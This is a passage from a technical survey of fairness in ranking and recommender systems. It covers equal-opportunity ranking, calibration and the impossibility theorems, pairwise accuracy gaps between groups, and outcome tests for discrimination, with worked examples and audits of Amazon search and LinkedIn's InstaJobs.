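$$\frac{\text{sum of scores of group } a \text{ in the top } k}{\text{sum of all scores of group } a} = \frac{\text{sum of scores of group } b \text{ in the top } k}{\text{sum of all scores of group } b}$$

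The argument for the criterion starts from a lottery. If there are more qualified people than places, drawing lots among them is a familiar way to be fair, and it gives each group places in proportion to its number of qualified members. A random reading order keeps those proportions on average but wastes most of the reader's time. The criterion keeps the proportions and lets the model put the most promising members of each group first.

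The algorithm sorts each group by score and then merges the two lists. At each step it compares the top remaining candidate from each group and takes the one that leaves the two groups' shares closer together. The paper's example is a medical trial with 17 patients in group *a*, who have had many diagnostic tests, and 8 in group *b*, who have not. The scores in each group add up to 4 eligible patients. The best patient in group *a* scores 0.9 and would add 0.9/4 to that group's share. The best in group *b* scores 0.6 and would add 0.6/4. The algorithm takes the *b* patient first because that leaves the smaller difference. Next it takes the *a* patient, which reduces the difference to 0.3/4, and then one more from each group. The table compares this order with a plain sort and with one that takes patients in proportion to the size of each group.

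| How the top four are chosen | Expected eligible, *a* | Expected eligible, *b* | Total | Difference in shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By score | 3.3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3.3 | 0.83 |
| In proportion to group size | 2.6 of 4 | 0.6 of 4 | 3.2 | 0.50 |
| Equal-opportunity ranking | 1.8 of 4 | 1.2 of 4 | 3.0 | 0.15 |

Candidates come in whole numbers, so the shares cannot match exactly at every depth. Rastogi and Joachims prove that they never differ by more than

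$$\frac12\left(\frac{\text{top score in } a}{\text{sum of scores in } a}+\frac{\text{top score in } b}{\text{sum of scores in } b}\right).$$

This limit is 0.19 in the medical example and 0.0007 in the admissions example, so the guarantee is much tighter for large pools. There is also a limit on how many relevant candidates the algorithm can miss compared with the best possible list that is equally fair at the same depth. For the top four patients, the shortfall is at most 0.24 of a patient. The shortfall is zero at any depth where the shares match exactly.

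### Calibration as an ingredient

Equal-opportunity ranking needs group-calibrated scores because the algorithm never observes who is qualified. It adds up a group's scores to estimate how many members are qualified, and that total is right only if the scores are calibrated. Calibration and fairness between groups conflict when items are simply sorted by score, but here calibration supports fairness. Doubling every score in one group would leave the order unchanged, because the algorithm divides each score by the group's total, but an error that affects only some of the group's items would not cancel out.

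*Improving Screening Processes via Calibrated Subset Selection* (Wang, Joachims and Gomez Rodriguez, 2022) uses calibration in a similar way to build shortlists. Calibrating a model separately within each group can guarantee, with high probability, that shortlists contain a chosen number of qualified candidates from each group, averaged over many pools of candidates. But the paper shows that even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the shortlist it produces for a single pool can be far from the best one.

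### Experiments and an audit of Amazon

Rastogi and Joachims first compared several methods on simulated groups of about 30 candidates each. They added up the difference in shares over every depth of the list. When the model had much more information about one group, this total was 15.4 for sorting by score, 6.0 for a random order and 1.1 for equal-opportunity ranking. In that case, equal-opportunity ranking kept 86% of sorting's advantage over a random order in finding relevant candidates. It kept nearly all of that advantage when the model had good information about both groups.

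They also tested an earlier method from *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (Singh, Kempe and Joachims, 2021), which had named uncertainty about merit as a primary cause of unfairness. The method randomly draws whether each candidate counts as relevant, based on that candidate's probability of being relevant, and then ranks candidates by the draws. It does not use group membership. In the simulations with very uneven information, its total was 11.8, and it kept only 63% of the advantage of sorting.

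The next test used 2018 US census records for 22,268 people in Alabama and 103,021 in New York. A model predicted who earned more than $50,000, as a stand-in for qualifying for some benefit, and the researchers calibrated its predictions separately for each racial group. They checked the rankings against the true incomes of people whose data had not been used to train the model. At every depth, equal-opportunity ranking included similar shares of Black and white high earners in Alabama, and of high earners from four groups in New York. It missed only a few more high earners than sorting by score, which misses the fewest in expectation.

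Rastogi and Joachims tested whether Amazon's search results favoured the company's own brands. They used real results from 1,485 searches recorded by the news organisation The Markup, which had also identified 158 Amazon brands. Each search returned exactly 60 products, at least three of them from Amazon brands. They estimated relevance with a public model released by Amazon researchers, after calibrating it on other searches. At some depths, the shares of relevant products from Amazon brands and from other brands differed more in Amazon's order than in the equal-opportunity order, in a way that may reflect favouring of Amazon's products. The evidence is weak, as they acknowledge, because the public model uses only product titles, while Amazon's ranker may also use star ratings and descriptions. An auditor with access to Amazon's own relevance scores could run the same test properly.

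### What the criterion costs, and whether it suits a feed

Equal-opportunity ranking requires more reading. In the admissions example, the staff would read about 1,300 files instead of 556 to fill the 500 places, and would admit about 416 majority and 84 minority applicants. They would read about 840 minority files to find those 84. Reading 1,300 files is still far less work than using a random order, which would take about 5,000.

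How much effort the extra reading wastes depends on which uncertain candidates the staff read. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) audited a tool that orders CVs for hiring committees at Dutch universities. An early version asked the committee to judge the CVs whose relevance was most uncertain, so that the tool could learn from the answers. In simulations with 300 synthetic CVs and 120 such judgments, the committee had to read 82% of the pile to find 95% of the relevant candidates, compared with 65% if it gave no judgments. The committee could otherwise have skipped most of the CVs the tool asked about. Equal-opportunity ranking should waste less effort, since it takes the candidates with the highest scores in each group rather than the most uncertain ones.

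Feeds raise a more basic difficulty because the platform allocates the scarce good, a place on the screen, before anyone knows whether the user will click. College staff read a file and find out whether the applicant is qualified before they award a place. Rastogi and Joachims assume that this review always reveals the truth, so an unqualified applicant who ranks high takes up some staff time but doesn't take anyone's place at the college.

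In this section's first example, with 20 items per group, sorting by predicted click rate fills the top ten places with group *a*'s best items, for an expected 1.0 click. Equal-opportunity ranking gives four of those places to group *a* and six to group *b*, for an expected 0.76 clicks. Users bear that loss, and no later review makes up for it. The pairwise gap also reverses, with A(a,b) falling from 0.83 to about 0.50 and A(b,a) rising from 0.52 to about 0.68. A ranker can therefore give each group an equal share of its clicks at every depth without achieving pairwise fairness, and vice versa.

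The extra places for group *b* produce click data that a plain sort would not, about items for which the model has little information. Rastogi and Joachims count this as a benefit, since future models could use the data to tell those items apart. But their method assigns those places for fairness and does not choose the items whose clicks would improve the model most, so a platform that mainly wants the data may find more efficient ways to collect it.

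Calibration is hardest to check for the groups that most need this kind of help. Petersen and colleagues show that the usual measures of calibration error are higher for smaller groups even when the scores are equally good. In a dataset of 4,652 young offenders in Catalonia, the figures for small groups were so uncertain that they supported almost no reliable conclusions about fairness.

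## What has been proved about having both

Lemma 1 uses a model that scores every item by its group's average click rate to show that group calibration does not guarantee pairwise fairness. An impossibility theorem would be stronger than this counterexample, because it would show that no ranker can have both properties. Such theorems exist for predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. How far they apply to pairs of items depends on which accuracies have to be equal.

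### The impossibility theorems for classification

The theorems grew out of a dispute over COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Defenders of COMPAS replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, showed that both observations could be true and that usually no tool could satisfy both sides. They set three conditions, given here in terms of items and clicks:

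- Group calibration, as defined earlier.
- Balance for the positive class: clicked items have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: unclicked items have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. The proof can be short. Take a group with base rate $\mu$, and let $x$ be the average score of its unclicked items and $y$ the average score of its clicked items. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

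$$(1-\mu)\,x + \mu\,y = \mu.$$

Balance requires $x$ and $y$ to be the same for both groups, so the equation has to hold for two different values of $\mu$. Both sides are straight lines in $\mu$, and two straight lines that meet twice are the same line. So $x=0$ and $y=1$, which means the model gives every unclicked item a 0 and every clicked item a 1, and no feed will manage that. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if a model nearly satisfies all three conditions, it must be nearly perfect or the base rates must be nearly equal.

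Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a related result for yes-or-no labels. If a group's base rate is $p$, its error rates are tied together by

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

FPR is the share of non-reoffenders the tool labels high risk, FNR is the share of reoffenders it fails to label high risk, and PPV is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend. In the data she used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If 60% of labelled people in each group reoffend and the tool misses 35% of reoffenders in each group, the formula gives false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. The useful exception is a tool whose high-risk labels are always correct, since both false positive rates are then zero.

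Chouldechova calls an equal PPV "predictive parity at a threshold". This differs from the score-by-score predictive parity defined earlier, and calibrated scores can fail it because the scores above the cut-off may be distributed differently in each group. Her theorem therefore applies less directly to a calibrated ranker than Kleinberg and colleagues' does.

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a calibrated model can sometimes satisfy one of the two balance conditions. The equation above rearranges to $\mu(1-y) = (1-\mu)x$, so for a calibrated model the base rate and $x$ together determine $y$. With base rates of 0.25 and 0.20, a model can give unclicked items an average score of 0.2 in both groups, but the clicked items must then average 0.4 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. Similarly, a calibrated model may be able to equalise any one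 weighted sum of the two kinds of error, but equalising two different sums again requires perfect prediction.

It may be impossible to equalise even one kind of error between groups while keeping scores calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues assume that engineers already have the best calibrated model they can get for each group, so they can equalise an error only by making predictions worse for the better-served group. Their method replaces a random portion of that group's scores with the group average. If replacing all of them still doesn't raise the error enough, no calibrated solution exists. This happened with COMPAS when they tried to equalise the average score of non-reoffenders. On income data, the method equalised the average error for high-earning men and women, but the gap in average error between low-earning men and women grew.

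### Why pairs are different

Korevaar and colleagues describe their own test, which compares near-tied pairs, as the ranking version of calibration, and Beutel and colleagues' measure as the ranking version of error rates. On this view, the conflict between the two extends the one from classification. The description is fair, but Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem does not transfer, because its conditions compare average scores and a pairwise measure depends only on the order. In Lemma 1's model, with scores of 0.06 and 0.04, the groups' average scores differ by only 0.02 among both clicked and unclicked items, yet the pairwise gap is 1, the largest possible.

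A stricter condition than balance, called *separation*, does connect the two. It requires clicked items to have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and likewise for unclicked items. A ranker that satisfies separation has the same accuracy for every kind of pair, because each comparison draws from the same two distributions. Separation also implies both balance conditions, so a group-calibrated model with unequal base rates cannot satisfy it unless its predictions are perfect. But pairwise parity between groups requires far less than separation. It is a single equation, A(a,b) = A(b,a), which very different distributions can satisfy.

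In classification, the theorems rule out separation for calibrated scores, but yes-or-no decisions made from those scores can still have equal error rates. Petersen and colleagues point out that people often misread the theorems in a similar way and conclude that calibrated scores rule out equal error rates. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) builds on the difference between scores and decisions by requiring the scores to be calibrated and the decisions to have equal error rates.

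Suppose scores are calibrated within each of two groups of items. In group *a*, 37.5% of items score 0.5 and the rest score 0.1, for a base rate of 0.25. In group *b*, 35% of items score 0.43 and the rest score 0.077, for a base rate of 0.20. If a platform shows only items that score above 0.3, then in each group it shows 75% of the items that users would click and 25% of those they would not, so the groups have equal error rates.

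When the same items are sorted, the *a* items at 0.5 rank above all the *b* items, and the *b* items at 0.077 rank below all the *a* items. A(a,b) is 0.94, and A(b,a) is 0.56. A calibrated model can therefore treat the two groups equally when filtering items but not when ranking them.

### Parity with unequal base rates

Now suppose the model loses its information about group *b* and gives every *b* item the group's average, 0.2. Group *a* is unchanged. This applies Pleiss and colleagues' replacement to the whole group.

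| Scores in group *b* | A(a,b) | A(b,a) | Accuracy within *a* | Accuracy within *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% at 0.43, 65% at 0.077 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All at 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The second row proves that inter-group parity and group calibration can coexist when base rates differ. The group *a* items that score 0.5 receive 0.1875 of the group's 0.25 clicks per item, or 75%, and they all rank above group *b*, so A(a,b) is 0.75. Of group *a*'s unclicked items, 0.5625 out of 0.75, or 75%, score 0.1 and rank below group *b*, so A(b,a) is also 0.75.

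The four accuracies do not depend on group *b*'s exact base rate. They would be the same whether its items all scored 0.12 or all scored 0.45, with click rates to match. So a large difference in base rates does not necessarily produce a gap.

But engineers can't rely on this, because nothing pushes the distribution of calibrated scores towards parity. In this example, reaching parity also made the ranking worse, since the ranker now orders group *b*'s own items at random.

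Another way to get parity is for both groups to have the same distribution of scores. If the scores are also group-calibrated and the two items in a pair are independent, swapping the groups changes nothing, so A(a,b) equals A(b,a). But a calibrated group's average score is its base rate, so identical distributions require identical base rates. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove the same requirement for any score that means the same thing in both groups, calibrated or not.

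Independence matters here too. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of user. The first clicks *a* items with probability 0.02 and *b* items with probability 0.05, the second with probabilities 0.05 and 0.10, and the third with probabilities 0.10 and 0.02. Both groups of items have the same three scores, equally often. But the *b* item ranks higher for two of the three kinds of user, so A(a,b) is 0.60 and A(b,a) is 0.89.

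### Equal accuracy for every kind of pair

The table's second row has parity between groups but not within them, where accuracy is 0.75 for *a* and 0.50 for *b*. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) requires the intra-group accuracies, as well as the inter-group ones, to be close to the overall accuracy. Could a group-calibrated ranker make all four accuracies exactly equal?

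It could not, unless the base rates are equal or the ranker is perfect. The following argument is this reference's own, and it assumes group-calibrated scores and independent pairs. It uses odds, $p/(1-p)$. Among items with score $p$ there are $p/(1-p)$ clicked items for each unclicked one, so a group's clicked items are distributed like its unclicked items with each score weighted by its odds. Let $o_a$ and $o_b$ be the odds of the two base rates. Let $D_{ab}$ be the average distance, in odds, between a random unclicked *a* item and a random unclicked *b* item, and let $D_{aa}$ and $D_{bb}$ be the same average for two unclicked items of one group. Writing A(a,a) for accuracy within group *a*, the definitions give

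$$o_a\big(A(a,b)-\tfrac12\big)+o_b\big(A(b,a)-\tfrac12\big)=\tfrac12 D_{ab},$$

$$o_a\big(A(a,a)-\tfrac12\big)=\tfrac14 D_{aa},\qquad o_b\big(A(b,b)-\tfrac12\big)=\tfrac14 D_{bb}.$$

If all four accuracies are equal, it follows that $2D_{ab}=D_{aa}+D_{bb}$. But by a standard result in statistics, $2D_{ab}$ is larger than $D_{aa}+D_{bb}$ unless the two distributions are identical. The unclicked items must therefore have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and so the same average odds. A group's average odds among unclicked items equal the odds of its base rate, so the base rates must be equal too. (A score of exactly 1 has infinite odds and needs separate treatment, which is where the exception for perfect prediction comes from.)

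The classification theorem therefore applies in full when all four accuracies must be equal. A somewhat weaker demand can be met, which is that the two intra-group accuracies match each other and the two inter-group accuracies match each other, without all four being the same. For example, if 24% of *a* items score 0.204, 41% of *b* items score 0.185, and all the rest score 0.065, the base rates are 9.8% and 11.4%. Accuracy, with ties split, is then about 0.643 within each group and 0.655 between groups in both directions. The equations above also show that when the accuracies match in this way, inter-group accuracy is never lower than intra-group accuracy.

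Satisfying all of these equalities would not prove that a ranker treats the groups alike, either. By the "Pokémon theorem" of Matsui Smola and Smola, if two groups' data differ, a model that satisfies any finite list of criteria comparing an average between the groups violates another criterion of that kind. In *Learning Fair Scoring Functions*, Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020) make the more practical objection that equal accuracies, as seen earlier, can hide a large difference at the top of the list. In their example, a bank's scores rank creditworthy people from two groups above defaulters equally often, but if the bank lends only to people with very high scores, it approves far more of the creditworthy people in one group. They propose instead matching the groups' error rates at the cut-offs that matter.

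### What happened with real data

These constructions don't show how large the gap is in practice. Kallus and Zhou measured it on several datasets about people. Their measure, xAUC, is A(a,b) without the requirement that both items belong to the same query.

The ordinary AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, is a weighted average of the four accuracies:

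$$\text{AUC}=\sum_{g,h} P(g\mid\text{positive})\,P(h\mid\text{negative})\,A(g,h).$$

Because of these weights, a model can have a high overall AUC and still rank a small group's items poorly. If group *b* supplies 1% of the positive cases and 1% of the negative cases, A(b,a) has a weight of about 0.01. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 would increase the AUC by only 0.003, so training for overall accuracy gives little reward for that improvement.

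In the reoffending data described earlier, the gap for people who did not reoffend (0.604 for Black defendants, 0.813 for white ones) is far larger than the standard errors of about 0.02. Kallus and Zhou also compare each group's members with everyone who had the opposite outcome, and the groups differ by 0.083 for people who did not reoffend and 0.125 for people who did. They conclude that the gap comes more from high-risk white defendants getting the benefit of the doubt than from low-risk Black defendants being denied it.

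A heart disease dataset is a cleaner example because the within-group AUC was 0.768 for both women and men. The model ranked a man who developed heart disease above a woman who did not in 79.5% of such pairs, but ranked a woman who developed it above a man who did not in 73.7%.

Kallus and Zhou state that the reoffending scores were calibrated by race, in line with other analyses. They support this with Brier scores (average squared errors) of 0.208 and 0.210. This is weak evidence because the Brier score mixes calibration with the ability to tell cases apart, as Petersen and colleagues note. In any case, these results are examples of a gap occurring alongside approximate calibration, like Lemma 1 but with realistic models. They don't show that the gap was unavoidable.

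### From pairs to positions

A producer might care less about pairs than about where an item appears on the page. Beutel and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that if a recommender achieves pairwise fairness, then clicked items with the same later engagement have the same expected position in both groups.

This refers to the version of pairwise fairness that compares a clicked item with unclicked items of any group. Inter-group parity alone is not enough. With parity at 0.75, as in the example, a list with eight items from each group can have three *a* items first, then all eight *b* items, then the other five *a* items. A clicked *a* item is in the top three 75% of the time and has an average position of 5, while a clicked *b* item has an average position of 7.5.

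The theorem also needs a condition on list length. With one click in a list of $n$ items and a pairwise accuracy of $A$, the clicked item's expected position is $1+(n-1)(1-A)$. If accuracy is 0.8 for both groups, but clicks on *a* items come from lists of 11 and clicks on *b* items from lists of 101, the expected positions are 3 and 21. The published proof omits this condition because it starts with queries in which users clicked an item from one group, but then averages list length over all queries.

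Equal average lengths may not be enough either. Suppose half of each group's clicks come from lists of 11 and half from lists of 101. If accuracy for *a* is 0.9 in short lists and 0.7 in long ones, and the reverse for *b*, both average 0.8 per click. The expected positions are 16.5 for *a* and 7.5 for *b*, because a mistake costs more places in a long list. (Counting every pair equally, so that long lists weigh more, would reveal this difference.)

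The theorem holds if retrieval returns the same number of candidates for every query and the user clicks exactly one of them. Beutel and colleagues' description of their system suggests that it retrieves a fixed number. Several clicks in one list also complicate the result, because a clicked item's position depends on all the items above it, while pairwise accuracy compares it only with unclicked items.

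### The limits of a single score

So far, every ranker has given each item a score and sorted by it. The theorems in Singh and colleagues' paper, whose proof the discussion of base rates touched on, concern what any ranker of this kind can achieve. They combine usefulness and fairness in one objective,

$$\alpha\,U-(1-\alpha)\,V.$$

$U$ is the sum of the items' relevance, with more weight on higher positions. $V$ is the difference between the groups in weighted relevance per item, computed separately for each query. For every $\alpha$ below 1, meaning whenever fairness has any weight, there is a set of items and a mix of queries for which no fixed scoring rule does as well as choosing the best order for each list. The first theorem proves this for scores without ties, and the second for scores with independent random noise.

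The result is stronger because its assumptions favour the scoring rule. The rule is given each item's true relevance and group, and engineers may design it knowing exactly which queries will arrive. It still fails because it scores each item separately, while the fairness of a placement depends on the other items in the list.

In a simulation with five kinds of item and eight items per list, Singh and colleagues could check every possible scoring rule. The best rules fell well short of the best list-by-list orders. A search that built each list from the top, keeping the four most promising partial lists at every step, came much closer to those orders.

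The theorems do not settle the question for pairwise fairness. They exclude position weights for which the first and last places add up to the same total as the second and second-to-last, and so on inwards. Weights that fall by an equal amount at each place have this property, and overall pairwise accuracy weights positions this way, because each unclicked item that moves above a clicked one lowers it by the same amount wherever in the list this happens. The pairwise gap also pools pairs from many queries, whereas $V$ compares the groups within each list. Singh and colleagues give an example in which scoring falls short on fairness across queries, but it uses their own measure of engagement.

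## Does a pairwise gap show that the ranker is biased?

The worked example with base rates of 6% and 4% had a pairwise gap of 0.46, although its ranker ordered the items as well as its information allowed. Whether that ranker is biased depends on how bias is defined. Economists who study discrimination usually mean that a decision-maker holds one group to a stricter standard than the decision-maker's goal requires. In a feed sorted by predicted click rate, this would mean placing a group *b* item below a group *a* item that users are less likely to click, which the ranker in the example never does. On another view, a ranker can also be unfair to a group if its mistakes disproportionately affect that group, and a pairwise gap is direct evidence of that.

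### Pairs that were never close

The economist Gary Becker proposed the original outcome test in 1957 to detect the first kind of bias. An investigator compares how often borrowers from two groups repay their loans, rather than how often the bank lends to each group. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank has probably demanded more of minority applicants.

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, use an invented example to show how an outcome test can mislead. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and police officers can easily tell which drivers have the higher chance. The officers search any driver, of either race, whose chance is at least 10%. They find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers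 and 50% of their searches of Black drivers, so by the outcome test, they appear to search Black drivers on weaker suspicion. But the success rates differ because they depend on how far above the 10% threshold the searched drivers are, not just on the threshold itself.

This is the problem of inframarginality. Bias shows at the margin, in cases that a decision-maker could have decided either way, but an average over all cases also depends on how far the other cases lie from the margin. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) extend the objection to error rates and AUC in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They argue that a difference in these metrics between groups reveals more about the groups' distributions of risk than about the quality of the decisions.

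The objection applies to pairwise accuracy too. A ranker has no cut-off, so its marginal cases are pairs with nearly equal scores. But A(a,b) also counts pairs with very different scores, such as 0.10 and 0.01.

In the earlier model with normally distributed log-odds, base rates of 6% and 4% and $v = 1$ give an A(a,b) of 0.84 and an A(b,a) of 0.66. Both become 0.76 if the ranker adds 0.427 to the log-odds of every *b* item. It then treats a *b* item with a 4% chance of a click as equal to an *a* item with a 6% chance, and a *b* item with a 6.8% chance as equal to an *a* item with a 10% chance. By Becker's standard, closing the gap this way makes a previously unbiased ranker biased against group *a*.

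Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same point with the COMPAS data. Suppose society wants to detain defendants whose risk of violent reoffending is at least 25%. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates would use a cut-off of 17% for one racial group and 31% for the other. This would jail some people whose risk is below 25% and release others whose risk is above it, and much of the resulting crime would fall on the released defendants' own communities. A later, longer version of the paper, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, concludes that decision-makers should state the outcomes they want and pursue them directly. In its example of college admissions, several popular fairness criteria lead to a class that is less diverse and less well prepared than the college could have had.

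### Who bears the cost of uncertainty

Even if we accept all of this, the ranker in the worked example still made 818 mistakes against group *b* and only 186 against group *a*. Each mistake hurt a creator who had made something the user wanted.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, give the moral argument for counting such cases. Their criterion, equal opportunity, requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. A perfect predictor always satisfies it. They say the criterion shifts the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the decision-maker. A platform, for instance, chooses which features to collect and how much to spend on data. If it must give both groups' wanted items the same chance, it loses clicks when its model is weak, so it has a reason to improve the model.

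A platform can remove the gap with little loss of accuracy. In the model with normally distributed log-odds, when a user clicks just one item in a pair of an *a* item and a *b* item, the calibrated order places the clicked item higher in 77% of such pairs, and the order with no gap does so in 76%.

Corbett-Davies and Goel doubt that the incentive works. In the COMPAS data, Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate than white defendants, but the predictions ordered people within each group about equally well (an AUC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants). The higher error rate therefore did not come from worse information. Corbett-Davies and Goel then deliberately worsened the predictions for Black defendants by giving larger and larger sets of high-risk and low-risk people the same average score. The false positive rates became equal when the AUC for Black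 defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance. Similarly, the ranker in an earlier example reached parity between groups by giving every *b* item the same score. A platform could therefore meet a parity requirement by discarding information, unless something else stops it.

A narrower version of the reply still holds. A pairwise gap shows that users are more likely to miss items they want when those items belong to one group rather than the other. This is a reason to look for better information about that group, whether or not the ranker has misjudged anything. The strength of that reason may depend on why the groups' click rates differ.

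People's judgments of fairness seem to depend partly on what they know about the groups. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer-detection systems for patients of two races. When participants had no information about differences between the groups, or saw that there were none, they preferred systems that were equally accurate for both. When they saw that models trained on each race separately differed in accuracy, they tended to rate a system that kept the difference as fairer. The paper's abstract and introduction contradict each other on whether an imbalance in the training data made people more or less willing to accept the difference. The participants came largely from a university's engineering department, its graduate dormitories and data science groups on LinkedIn, and they judged medical systems,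 so the study is only loosely relevant to creators in a feed.

### Is calibration itself a requirement of fairness?

Loi and Heitz (2021) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that a failure of calibration proves bias in some uses but not in others. They use "calibration" to mean predictive parity, which is a weaker condition. They take their definition of discrimination from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. Roughly, a practice discriminates if it treats people worse because they belong to a socially important group, and either repeating it leaves that group worse off or it is motivated by hostility or a belief that the group is inferior.

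In their first case, Ann and Bob use a service that shows them a score for each film, which is meant to be the chance that they will enjoy it. A film they like is worth 1 to them, a film they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0, so they should watch whenever the chance is above one half. The scores are accurate for women but not for men. If the true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, Ann gains an average of 0.25 per film she considers. If Bob's scores are too high by 0.2, he also watches films that he has only a 30% to 50% chance of liking, and his average gain falls to 0.21. Every man who uses the service has the same problem, so it discriminates against men.

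Equal error rates would not protect Bob, because the men's mistakes could still be worse than the women's. If men and women choose the wrong film equally often, but the men's mistakes are films with a 10% chance and the women's are films with a 40% chance, the average loss per mistake is 0.8 for the men and 0.2 for the women.

In the second case, a judge deciding on parole applies different cut-offs to men and women to equalize their error rates, so a label of "high risk" corresponds to different reoffending rates for the two sexes. Loi and Heitz assume that the only harm is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. Men and women then suffer this harm at the same average rate, so the judge does not discriminate, even though the labels fail the calibration test.

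A feed is more like the judge's case, because the platform uses the scores to decide where creators' posts go, and creators do not use them to make their own choices. Under the film argument, creators therefore have no claim to calibrated scores, though viewers would have one if the platform showed them the scores. The judge's case does not settle which standard creators should prefer, because that depends on how one counts harm. Pairwise accuracy measures the harm if a creator is harmed whenever a wanted item ranks below an unwanted one. If a creator is instead harmed by ranking below an item that users were less likely to want, an investigator has to look at the margin. Loi and Heitz add that their conclusions hold only for this definition of discrimination.

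### Swapping neighbours in a ranked list

For yes-or-no decisions, Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, reduce the problem of inframarginality by combining two tests. In their example, a bank lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and borrowers from one group repay 71% of the time, compared with 64% for the other. Becker's test would indicate that the first group faced a stricter standard. But that group also gets loans more often, which points the other way, so the combined test does not indicate discrimination. Gaebler and Goel prove that a group that gets loans less often and repays more often does face a stricter standard, provided that its share of applicants steadily rises or steadily falls as the chance of repayment increases. This condition can fail when the lender predicts repayment better in one group than in the other,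 and rankers often have similarly uneven information.

Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu (2021), in *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists*, adapt Becker's idea to rankings. They assume that an auditor sees the order of the list, the group of each candidate and the eventual outcomes, but not the scores or the features. They call a ranker unbiased if it maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_r w_r\, Y_r,$$

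where $Y_r$ is the outcome of the candidate in place $r$ and the weights $w_r$ are larger for higher places. Such a ranker sorts candidates by expected outcome, whatever their group.

Now take all the lists with a woman in third place and a man in fourth, and imagine swapping the two. If the men in fourth place have better outcomes on average than the women in third, the swap would raise the total, and the ranker cannot have been maximising it. So for neighbouring places $k$ and $k+1$, and for each combination of groups $G$ in those places, an unbiased ranker must satisfy

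$$E\big[\,Y_k - Y_{k+1} \;\big|\; G_k,\, G_{k+1}\,\big] \ge 0.$$

Checking neighbouring places is enough, because the inequalities for places further apart follow by addition. The paper's full version conditions on the group of every candidate in the list, but 30 candidates from two groups allow about a billion patterns, so in practice the paper conditions only on the groups in the two places being compared.

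The condition is an inequality because the auditor cannot tell which decisions were close. If the ranker was indifferent between the two candidates, their expected outcomes should be equal. But the candidate in third place may have been clearly better than the one in fourth, in which case a good ranker should produce a positive difference. Roth and colleagues prove that when all the inequalities hold, no test can establish bias from this data, because an unbiased ranker with some hidden information could have produced exactly the same lists and outcomes.

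A small bias can therefore escape detection. Suppose the expected outcomes of 11 candidates are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Adjacent outcomes then differ by about 0.08 on average, so a ranker could subtract somewhat less than that from every woman's score without breaking an inequality. With 100 candidates, the average difference is about 0.01, so a bias would have to be much smaller to go undetected.

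The researchers tried the test on InstaJobs, a LinkedIn algorithm that decided which members to notify about a job opening. It scored members on the chance that they would apply and the chance that a recruiter would respond to the application. InstaJobs did not produce ranked lists, so the researchers built them by sorting up to 11 of the top-scoring notified members for each of about 193,000 jobs. This let them check the test against the scores and avoid the complication that people ranked higher may get more attention.

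Where a woman was ranked directly above a man, the man had the better average outcome at all ten places compared, and the difference was statistically significant at eight. The joint test gave a p-value of 0.00042. Where a man was ranked directly above a woman, the man also had the better outcome, as expected for the higher-ranked candidate. Men also had better outcomes than women with the same score. The algorithm was therefore undervaluing men. LinkedIn has since retired this version of the algorithm.

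### Comparing near-tied pairs

A company that audits its own ranker can see the scores and find the close calls directly. Korevaar and colleagues' test, matched pair calibration, does this. For a group $g$, it takes pairs of items from the same query in which the item from $g$ scores the same as an item from outside the group or slightly lower. It then averages the difference in outcomes:

$$\text{MPC}_\epsilon(g) = \operatorname{average}\big(y_i - y_{i'}\big) \quad \text{over pairs with } 0 \le s_{i'} - s_i \le \epsilon,$$

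where $i$ belongs to $g$, $i'$ does not, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference in score that counts as close. If users click 6% of the group's items in these pairs and 5% of the items just above them, the result is 0.01 and the ranker undervalues the group. A negative result suggests that it overvalues the group. For exact ties, a fair ranker should give zero, so the inequality becomes an equality and smaller biases show up.

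Korevaar and colleagues prove that if the measure is positive, adding a small amount $\alpha$ to the score of every item in the group raises the expected value of the ranking, measured by the same kind of weighted sum that Roth and colleagues use. The proof breaks the new order into swaps, each of which moves one of the group's items above an item that had scored at most $\alpha$ higher. A positive measure means that such a swap improves the ranking on average.

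The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the measure must be positive at every degree of closeness up to $\alpha$, not just on average. Second, the expected difference in outcome between two items must depend only on the difference in their scores, not on the user, the query or how high the scores are. The second assumption is demanding because, in most feeds, a post's advantage over its neighbour will vary between users.

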